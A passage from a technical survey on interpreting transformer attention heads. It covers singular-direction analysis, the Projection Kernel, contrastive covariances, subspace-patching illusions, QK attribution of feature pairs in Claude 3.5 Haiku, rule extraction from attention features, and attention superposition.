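|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gendered pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% |

On IOI, accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Exact match on Greater-Than was 33%, which casts doubt on Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that pruning has minimal effect on all three tasks. The masks still preserved predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or random ones.

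The researchers then examined L9H6, which Wang and colleagues had labelled a name mover. One direction in the head separates names from actions, with an average activation of +3.5 on names and −4.4 on words such as "went" and "gave". Another is active on names, often more strongly on the first mention. In one sentence, its activation was 5.22 on the first "Kevin" and 2.07 on the second. A third is 20 to 25 times more active on the first token of a text than on any other.

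A single label for the head hides these differences. But separating names from actions and noticing names could both be steps in finding a name to copy, so they aren't evidence that L9H6 has unrelated functions. The third direction is a better candidate for a separate function, and it may relate to the common tendency of heads to attend to the first token when their main function doesn't apply. Most of the evidence for these three roles concerns when each direction is active, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't fully establish what each direction causes.

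They had more direct evidence in the pronoun task. They found output directions that favour "he" or "she", and changing the activation along these directions flipped the model's choice every time.

### Comparing the whole subspaces of two heads

Merullo and colleagues improved the composition score by computing it for one component of a weight matrix at a time. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, kept all the directions but weighted them equally. They argue that the composition score depends too much on the directions with large singular values.

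They compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional subspace that a later head's query, key or value reads from. They first find the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the $i$-th pair, the Projection Kernel is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i .$$

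The score is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 64 if they are identical. The approximation gives an average of 5.3 for two random subspaces in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. If two heads shared one direction exactly and were otherwise random, the score would rise to about 6.2. A single shared channel could therefore stand out against this baseline, though real weights vary more than random ones.

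Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each score and checked how well the ranking picked out 36 labelled heads, most of which came from the IOI circuit. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better:

| Model | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

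In GPT-2 small, the composition score does little better than chance, since a quarter of the heads have labels and a random ranking would therefore score about 0.25. The two measures agree closely over all pairs of heads but not among the highest-scoring pairs, which a researcher would investigate first.

The Projection Kernel scores were also high between L4H7 and many other heads. L4H7 attends mostly to its own position. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that it reads from directions many earlier heads write to and passes the information on. But the residual stream already carries information forward, so it isn't clear what L4H7 adds.

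The kernel misses some connections that interventions have established, such as the one from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an S-inhibition head. Three other similarity measures did better for value connections in GPT-2 small. The test uses labels from a single task, so it can't show whether the composition score is better at finding other kinds of connection.

### Why a singular direction may not be a feature

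SVD requires the directions in each set to be at right angles, but a model's features don't have to be. Suppose a head matches feature $f_1$ at the destination with $g_1$ at the source, and $f_2$ with $g_2$, so that $W_{QK} = f_1 g_1^\top + f_2 g_2^\top$. If all four vectors have length one and $f_1 \cdot f_2 = g_1 \cdot g_2 = 0.5$, the SVD is

$$W_{QK} = 1.5\, p\, p'^\top + 0.5\, m\, m'^\top,$$

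where $p$ points along $f_1 + f_2$ and $m$ along $f_1 - f_2$, and $p'$ and $m'$ do the same for $g_1$ and $g_2$. The stronger channel responds to both features, and the weaker one to the difference between them. Neither direction is a feature.

Making the features orthogonal doesn't solve the problem, because both singular values are then 1, and the SVD doesn't determine the directions when singular values are equal. Rotating $f_1$ and $f_2$ in their plane, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the same way, gives an equally valid decomposition. The SVD recovers the original features only if they are orthogonal and the head matches them with different strengths.

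The directions also depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W^{h'} W^{h} = (W^{h'} A)(A^{-1} W^{h}),$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are an earlier and a later head. The interaction between the heads stays the same, but the composition score generally changes, and so do the singular directions. The Projection Kernel doesn't avoid this either, because stretching the residual stream changes the angles between subspaces. The normalization steps in real models do limit which changes of coordinates leave the model's behaviour intact.

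Whether singular directions match features therefore has to be tested empirically. Franco and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two often match, and many of their own signals have recognizable descriptions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify the assumption, and that a task may depend on combinations of weaker directions.

### Starting from a feature instead

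*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method that starts with a feature and uses data to find where a head represents it. For each query $q$, the researchers choose a key $k^+$ that matches the query on the feature and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\, {k^+}^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\, {k^-}^\top].$$

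Suppose the feature $z$ is either 1 or −1. It adds $z a$ to the query, $z b$ to a matching key and $-z b$ to a mismatched key. The other parts of the keys cancel on average, which leaves $\Delta C = 2 a b^\top$. This rank-one matrix contains the feature's direction in both the queries and the keys. For features with more dimensions, the researchers apply SVD to $\Delta C$ and count how many singular values are needed to account for 99% of its squared size.

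They tested this on small attention heads that they trained to match two features of known rank. When the ranks added up to less than the head's dimension, the method recovered both. Swapping two tokens' keys within the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other. When the features didn't fit, the head stored them in superposition, and the method no longer recovered their ranks.

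In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the researchers first studied heads that pick out items in a category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. The subspace for each of five categories had rank one. Swapping keys within the combined five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention than swapping them within a random subspace, but it did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use other information.

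They then used prompts that put objects in boxes and ask which box holds the jam. Some heads can find the answer using either the order in which the object appeared or its identity. The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity subspace rank 9 or 10. Changing either one moved some of the attention between boxes, and changing both moved most of it. A whole-head analysis would show only that the head attends to the right box. With these subspaces, they could split the head's attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, which might not have been visible in the final attention pattern. They also used the method to find low-rank subspaces in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

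The method needs no training, but the researcher has to know which feature to look for. It can also group several of the model's features into one. In the small trained heads, a feature with several independent coordinates sometimes became several channels. Because the method works with queries and keys directly, its results can again depend on the coordinates chosen for them. Stretching queries and shrinking keys to compensate doesn't change the exact rank of $\Delta C$, but it can change how many directions it takes to reach 99%.

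### When patching a subspace creates an effect

Several of these studies test a subspace by changing the activation only along certain directions. To patch along a unit vector $v$, a researcher takes an activation $h$ from one prompt and gives it the value along $v$ from another prompt's activation $h'$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v^\top h' - v^\top h\big)\, v .$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the patch can change the output as expected even when the model does not store the information along $v$, because the patch can activate a normally dormant pathway.

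They illustrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third carries information from input to output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. Patching the third value alone has the same effect on the output. The patch along $v$ works by using variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, although the result makes $v$ seem to carry the input.

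Removing the direction instead of patching it would be just as misleading. Setting the activation along $v$ to zero turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0. Another direction normally cancels the effect of the activation along $v$, and either intervention disrupts that cancellation.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They trained single directions to carry the position of the names, one in the hidden layer of an MLP and one in the residual stream. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Its output matrix ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer, so a direction there can easily contain a part that nothing reads. The researchers removed that part and patched again:

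| What they patched | Preference for correct name removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP's output uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% in the first column means that the model ended up scoring the wrong name higher on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the unread part, but the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also used the name movers' attention scores to calculate the residual-stream direction that most changes those heads' choice between the two names. That direction gave a good result as well (111.5%).

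Merullo and colleagues responded to this objection by patching the subspaces that their S-inhibition heads write to, which removed 97.5% of the preference and switched 35% of the answers. They compared this with the −8% from patching the whole MLP, but a large effect doesn't rule out the illusion. A better argument is that patching the whole S-inhibition heads also has a large effect, whereas in the MLP only the single-direction patch worked. By the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, inverting only the position signal in the S-inhibition heads changes the logit difference from 3.30 to −1.32.

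A head's QK directions avoid one part of the problem, because every direction with a nonzero singular value can affect the head's attention scores. But their contributions can still cancel. If two directions add 5 and −5 to a score, removing the first has a large effect even though the two together contribute nothing. Franco and Crovella's noise rule and the greedy removal in ACC++ could both select the positive term here.

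Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They see the effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations, because activations usually vary across inputs in some directions that don't affect later layers. They also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third hidden value carries the input, but part of its direction lies in the space that doesn't affect the output. When they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

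This calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it to length one. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the whole line that the vector spans. Under that definition the output is 5, so the third value passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. Their broader criticism still has some force, because the misleading direction $v$ passes the rescaled test too. The toy network has one output, so only one line in the hidden space affects it, and every direction with any effect reduces to that line. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where one can rotate the coordinates so that $v$ becomes the faithful direction. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

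The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing half the model's preference. But GPT-2 small normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of an average preference would reduce this to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction, even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for any others.

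Wu and colleagues then used the same training method to look for the position signal in layer 8. A direction in the combined output of the attention layer switched the answer 48% of the time. No direction within a single head switched it at all, and a direction across L8H6 and L8H10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, switched it less than 20% of the time. They conclude that the signal is spread over many heads. Merullo and colleagues had changed L9H9's attention using L8H10 alone, but they set L8H10's output to values they chose and measured attention rather than the final answer. A head that contributes only part of the signal could easily change L9H9's attention in their test and still never switch the answer in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

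## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Because singular directions may not match a model's features, researchers can instead learn a dictionary of features from the residual stream and work out how attention heads match and move them. Kamath and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025, mainly to fill a gap in attribution graphs.

### What frozen attention hides

In the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing*, most nodes are features that are active on one prompt. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

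$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input. This only works if everything between the two features is linear, which is why the researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors. The target's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, so it makes sense to ask how much each source contributed.

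With the attention patterns frozen, a head that connects the two features adds $A_{ij}\, v_t^\top W_{OV}\, v_s$ to $w_{s \to t}$. Here $v_s$ is the direction the source writes at position $j$, and $v_t$ is the direction the target reads at position $i$. The edge weight is the sum of the contributions from all the heads, and chains of heads in successive layers, that connect the two features.

The graph therefore shows neither why a head attended to position $j$ nor which heads contributed to the edge.

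For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". From this edge we learn only that the model predicted "Sally" because the name came up earlier. Elhage and colleagues could already explain more in 2021, using whole heads in a two-layer model. In another example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend. They found many prompts on which the missing information made their graphs "essentially useless".

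According to a 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the core remaining problem is understanding why models attend where they do. But many researchers still freeze attention patterns. For example, the graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) include the heads' OV circuits but not their QK circuits.

### Writing a score as a sum over feature pairs

To explain why a head attended where it did, Kamath and colleagues use QK attribution, which relies on the score being bilinear. An SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites the vectors at the destination $i$ and the source $j$ as

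$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n c_n f_n + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

The $f$'s are feature directions, $a_m$ and $c_n$ are their activations at the two positions, $b$ is a constant vector that the SAE always adds, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \underbrace{\sum_{m,n} a_m c_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_m a_m f_m^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_n c_n\, b^\top W_{QK} f_n + b^\top W_{QK}\, b}_{\text{bias terms}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + (x_i - \varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j}_{\text{error terms}}.$$

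The interaction weight $f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n$ depends only on the head and the dictionary. The prompt determines the activations that multiply it.

Suppose two query features are active at the destination, with strengths 2 and 1, and two key features are active at the source, with strengths 1 and 3. The interaction weight is 1.5 between the first query feature and the first key feature, and −0.5 between the second query feature and the second key feature. The other two weights are zero, and so are the bias and error terms.

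| Query feature | Key feature | Interaction weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, strength 2 | First, strength 1 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Second, strength 1 | Second, strength 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| | | **Score** | **1.5** |

The attribution shows that the score of 1.5 comes from a strong match partly cancelled by a negative contribution, though a single weak match could have produced the same score. We can test this by removing each query feature separately. Removing the second should raise the score to 3, and removing the first should lower it to −1.5.

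A real attention score has far more feature pairs than this. If a hundred features are active at each position, one score has 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by the size of their contribution and examine the largest.

### Which heads carried an edge

A model computes a score for every head and every pair of positions, and most of them don't matter for a given output. To find the ones that do, Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading for each head on each edge of the graph. If the source feature is in one layer and the target is in the next, the loading of head $h$ is

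$$\ell_h = a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top W_{OV}^h v_s)\, A^h_{ij}.$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are directions from the SAE's decoder, and $a_t$ is the target's activation. The loadings sum to the part of the edge that runs through attention. The rest runs through the MLP or the residual connection.

For example, let $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 1$. One head has an OV weight of 1 between the two features and places 0.8 of its attention on the source, so its loading is 1.6. Another has an OV weight of −0.5 and places 0.9 of its attention on the source, so its loading is −0.9. The edge is the sum of these loadings, only 0.7, because the two larger effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. A researcher who looked only at the attention patterns would see both heads attending to the same token and might assume they were doing the same thing.

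The formula works only for features one layer apart. In a transcoder graph, an edge can skip many layers, and at each one the information can pass through any head or go straight along the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer and five attention layers in between, there are $13^5$, or about 370,000, possible routes. The total effect of all the routes is easy to calculate, but dividing it among them is much harder.

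Kamath and colleagues therefore interrupt the routes with features at every layer, so that no edge runs through a chain of heads. They considered replacing the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, training SAEs on each attention layer's output, and training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. They chose the residual stream because the other two options accumulate reconstruction error from layer to layer, until the error nodes dominate the graph.

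Transcoders make the effect of one feature on another linear, even when it passes through an MLP. Because the researchers use SAEs on the residual stream instead, they have to estimate effects through the MLPs from gradients. These estimates may be hard to interpret, or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

Many heads can contribute to the same edge, even within a single layer. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that dozens of attention components affect individual edges in ordinary attribution graphs. To reduce this number, they add a binary gate to every attention weight and train the model to keep as few gates open as possible without losing much accuracy. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections between tokens, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B used 0.44%.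 Having so few connections makes it easier to tell which heads produce an edge. However, the resulting graph explains the retrained model, and the original may have used its extra connections in ways that the graph doesn't show.

### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find that a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the model's prediction. According to the QK attributions, these heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

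The researchers tested this on the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only from the input to those heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it, but the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for an aunt instead.

The researchers think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

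They also traced how "Sally" came to carry information about "Aunt". Another set of heads connects an "Aunt" feature at the first "Aunt" to a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". These heads' attention scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". This can't be the whole explanation, because if the text contained several titles, the heads would need to attend to the one just before the name, and these features don't distinguish between them.

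A longer version of the prompt shows why explaining a score may take more than one pair of features. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interact across the two sides. The cross terms between these pairs are small, so there are at least two independent matches. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

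### Multiple choice

Another prompt asks what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features at the "B" token, but not why it chose B over A and C.

The heads that carry these edges match two features. Luger and colleagues later described the query-side feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" and the key-side feature as "correct answer". The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads tend somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context.

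Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features at option B, either alone or while strengthening them at A or C. The results supported their explanation. They show that the model uses these features to select an answer, but not how it identifies 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of World War II seem to be involved, but error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace the computation further.

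### The colour of a banana

In a third prompt, the model has to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the colour in the question.

Working back from the answers, they found a "plausible properties of things" feature in the yellow prompt and a "discordant statements" feature in the red one. Both get strong input from features at the "banana" token. Those source features are fairly generic, and although they vary somewhat between the prompts, the differences don't explain why they lead to opposite results. The clearer difference was in the heads that carried the edges:

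| | "Yellow" prompt | "Red" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the edge | Features at "banana" | Mostly similar features at "banana" |
| Target of the edge | "Plausible properties of things" | "Discordant statements" |
| Heads that carry the edge | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
| Effect of the colour-banana pair on concordance heads' scores | Positive | Negative |
| Effect of the colour-banana pair on discordance heads' scores | Negative | Positive |

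The concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and the discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. Each group then writes a different conclusion. A graph that doesn't identify the heads shows only that "banana" features led to "plausible properties" in one case and to "discordant statements" in the other. It leaves out the step where the model compares the colour with the fruit.

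To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the input to these heads' queries, without changing the prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one head could flip the answer. It was harder to change "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads than "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. The researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to be accepted as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

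The same heads also seem to check sums. When the question is whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature for numbers that are five apart interacts with a key feature for "5". This interaction raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. If the prompt has 6 instead of 5, both effects reverse. Here too, there was no clear evidence that the model worked out the sum first.

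A whole-head study might have found both groups of heads by ablation. Kamath and colleagues also noticed, without needing features, that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. But they needed the features to see what the heads were comparing on this prompt, and the head loadings to see that there were two groups. They call their conclusion preliminary because they don't yet know which properties these heads can check.

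### From single prompts to rules

A QK attribution explains one score on one prompt, so it doesn't always reveal a general rule such as the year cutoff in the line-width head.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules in the weights instead. They train a separate SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and try to predict when each output feature $u$ will be active. For a query feature $q$ and a key feature $k$, they calculate two numbers:

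$$\text{attention score}(q, k) = f_q^\top W_{QK} f_k, \qquad \text{value score}(k) = u^\top W_V f_k.$$

The first measures how strongly $q$ attends to $k$, and the second measures how much $k$ activates the output feature once the head attends to it. If both are positive, they give a skip-gram rule, meaning that the output feature should be active when $k$ appears somewhere before $q$. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" came earlier.

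Other rules describe what prevents a feature from being active. One feature's skip-gram rule pairs "://" with a later "com", as in a web address. But if "twitter" also appears, that word draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and the competing key a distractor. They also found a few counting rules, such as one in which a feature is more active when the word "games" appears several times.

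They selected up to 10,000 pairs of key and query features for each output feature and ranked them by their weights or by a gradient. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output features well, though they worked less well in later layers. But the test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 texts where a feature was most active from 100 texts where it was completely inactive, so we learn little about how well the rules describe weak activations.

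It isn't clear how common distractors are, because the paper gives the share of features that have one as over a quarter in one place and a majority in another. Among texts that match a skip-gram rule, 5% to 25% also contain the distractor, and the output feature is less active in those texts on average. To test whether the distractor was the cause, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts. The more copies they added, the less active the feature became. People who read only the texts where a feature is most active would miss this effect, because nothing suppressed the feature in those texts.

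The rules also assume that the same key feature attracts the attention and supplies the content. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this needn't be true. For example, an output feature might be active whenever the previous token is an adjective. The head finds the previous token by its position, but that token's adjective feature activates the output feature.

The Haiku cases have the same structure. In the multiple-choice prompt, "correct answer" attracts the attention, but the heads copy the letter. A full account of one head's effect can therefore need four features, one each for the query, key, value and output. Luger and colleagues give all four for the rhyming head at the end of "gleam". The query feature marks an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature marks a line break after an "ee" sound. The value feature marks the token as a line break, and the output feature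 predicts another line break.

Comparing every pair of features becomes impractical for large dictionaries, since one with 10 million features has 100 trillion pairs for each head. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid comparing pairs by using only the weights to measure how much each feature can affect the queries and keys in the next layer. Features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 had the most effect on attention in the middle layers. They point out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without matching any recognizable token, so a description based on tokens could miss what it does. But their measure doesn't show which features would attend to each other, and it normalizes each feature by itself, whereas the model normalizes the whole residual stream.

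### Separating the average from the specific

Some of what determines a head's attention is the same in every text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates this default behaviour from the effect of the current text. The researchers first calculate the model's average activation $\mu_i$ at each position. They then train a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs several layers from one set of features, on the differences from that average. Leaving out the bias vectors in the queries and keys, if $x_i = \mu_i + \delta_i$, the score splits into four terms:

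$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \mu_i^\top W_{QK}\, \mu_j + \mu_i^\top W_{QK}\, \delta_j + \delta_i^\top W_{QK}\, \mu_j + \delta_i^\top W_{QK}\, \delta_j .$$

Suppose a destination token can attend to one nearby source and one distant source, with these made-up scores:

| Term | What it shows | Nearby source | Distant source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average query, average key | Which positions the head favours by default | 2 | 0 |
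| Average query, specific key | Which tokens attract attention from any query | 0 | 1 |
| Specific query, average key | Whether this query raises scores in general | 4 | 4 |
| Specific query, specific key | What this query and this key have in common | 0 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **6** | **8** |

The head favours nearby tokens by default, but the features at the distant source outweigh this preference, so that source gets 88% of the attention. The third term is the largest, but it has no effect here because it adds 4 to both scores. The researchers found that in practice this term is usually fairly uniform across positions, so it mostly cancels.

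The same thing can happen with QK attributions. If we ignore normalization and rotary encoding, a term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every source's score, so it can be the largest term on the list without affecting where the head attends. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature does matter, because it can differ between sources. Haiku's general tendency to attend to names is an example.

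The researchers expanded the last term into pairs of features in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. In the example they show, one pair is much stronger than the others. If this is typical, a few pairs might be enough to approximate a head's attention. They haven't tested that, since their paper is mainly about MLPs and they present their analysis of attention as a first step.

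### Competition, position and error

Even a complete list of terms explains only the score, while the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other sources. It is easier to explain why a head preferred one source to another. For two sources $j$ and $m$,

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im},$$

and the difference on the right splits exactly into feature pairs, bias terms and error terms. The difficulty is choosing what to compare. A long prompt has thousands of possible sources, and the one that matters may be a token that the head ignored because something lowered its score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving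 A a higher score. Nobody would notice this by studying one pair of tokens at a time.

Position causes a different problem. GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream, so it can appear among the features. Friedman and colleagues' lists include features for particular positions, such as 69 and 81. They suggest that a negative interaction between positions could cancel the match between "If" and "then" when the two words are far apart, which would limit the skip-gram rule to short distances. With rotary encoding, position isn't in the residual stream. The interaction weight between two features instead changes with the distance between the tokens, so a single number can't describe it. Kamath and colleagues think their method extends to this case, but they left the effect of position for later work.

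Friedman and colleagues leave the error terms out. Kamath and colleagues keep them, which makes the sum exact, but nobody can say what the terms represent. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also leaves an unexplained remainder, though it finds its subspaces without an SAE. Even when an SAE reconstructs the whole residual stream well, the error terms may still be large for a particular head, because the head reads only a small part of the stream and the error could be concentrated there.

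### Dependence on the dictionary

The feature pairs also depend on which dictionary the researchers trained. *Circuit Tracing* examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A head that always responds to the same thing could therefore seem to use a different feature pair on each prompt. To avoid this, researchers often group similar features by hand, which adds another judgement to the result.

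A dictionary can also be too small. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* used 16,000 features for a residual stream with about 2,000 dimensions, and many of the features mixed several meanings. Their automatic labels were often poor too, and labels about "product descriptions" kept appearing on unrelated text. The arithmetic of a QK attribution is correct regardless of the labels, but people read the labels to judge whether an explanation makes sense.

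One remedy is to train the dictionary to make attention easier to explain. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work that trained SAEs to explain scores with as few feature pairs as possible, and Friedman and colleagues suggest favouring features that give short rules. The resulting explanations would be easier to read, but they would be short partly because the training rewarded shortness. Only interventions on the original model, like those on the banana prompt, could show whether it relies on those pairs.

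## Learned attention features that replace heads

The methods so far all keep the model's own heads, even when they separate a head's inputs or the directions it reads. If several heads perform one function together, dividing up any one of them won't isolate that function. Some researchers therefore train new units to replace the whole attention layer.

### Attention superposition and its toy models

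Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model can carry out one attention function with several heads, each of which also serves other functions. Suppose one head puts half its attention on token A and half on token B. A second head puts half on B and half on the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero. If the second head writes the same kind of content as the first but with the opposite sign, B's contributions cancel, and the two heads together move information only from A, although neither head attends only to A.

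Researchers have built several toy models to find out when this would happen. An early one, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), used rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is *a*, predict *A*" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is *b*, predict *B*". A head that attends to 0 copies the same content from it whatever the current token is, so one head can't apply both rules. When there were more rules than heads, the model seemed to need superposition.

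Two heads were enough. A copying head attends to the current token and predicts *A* after *a* and *B* after *b*, whether or not 0 has appeared. A negative copying head cancels that prediction unless 0 has appeared. It could do this by attending to 0 when 0 is present and writing nothing, and otherwise attending to the current token and writing the opposite of what the copying head writes. Each head has one job, and the task looked like superposition only because the researchers had assumed that each rule was a separate function.

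*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* used a different task, in which the answer depends on which two of four signal tokens appeared earlier. One head learned to attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and a second head learned the reverse order. When the two signal tokens were different, each head therefore attended to a different one. Each head boosted every answer consistent with the token it attended to, so only the correct answer was boosted by both.

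The heads also used the information that they hadn't attended to a number. If the first head attends to 4, then neither 2 nor 3 can be present, so the head can rule out answers that involve them. But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve this task, and one of the post's authors later wrote that they were much less impressed by the work, though they still found some of the heads' behaviour interesting.

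A January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread described another toy model of the problem. According to He and colleagues, the model had five known attention functions in superposition over two heads. None of these toy models shows that large language models also put attention functions in superposition.

### Four replacements

The main learned replacements differ in how much of the original heads they keep:

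| Replacement | What researchers train | What it inherits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention output | Features of the layer's output | The heads' attention patterns and values | Why the heads attend where they do |
| Multi-token transcoder | What each feature reads and writes, and how it mixes the heads' patterns | The heads' attention patterns | Why the heads attend where they do |
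| Lorsa | New QK circuits, with one value direction and one output direction per unit | No attention patterns, only the layer's input and the output it has to match | Whether the original heads compute the output in the same way |
| Complete replacement model | Lorsa units for attention layers and transcoders for MLPs | No attention patterns or MLP neurons | Whether the original model uses the same steps |

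All four also leave some reconstruction error.

### SAEs on attention output

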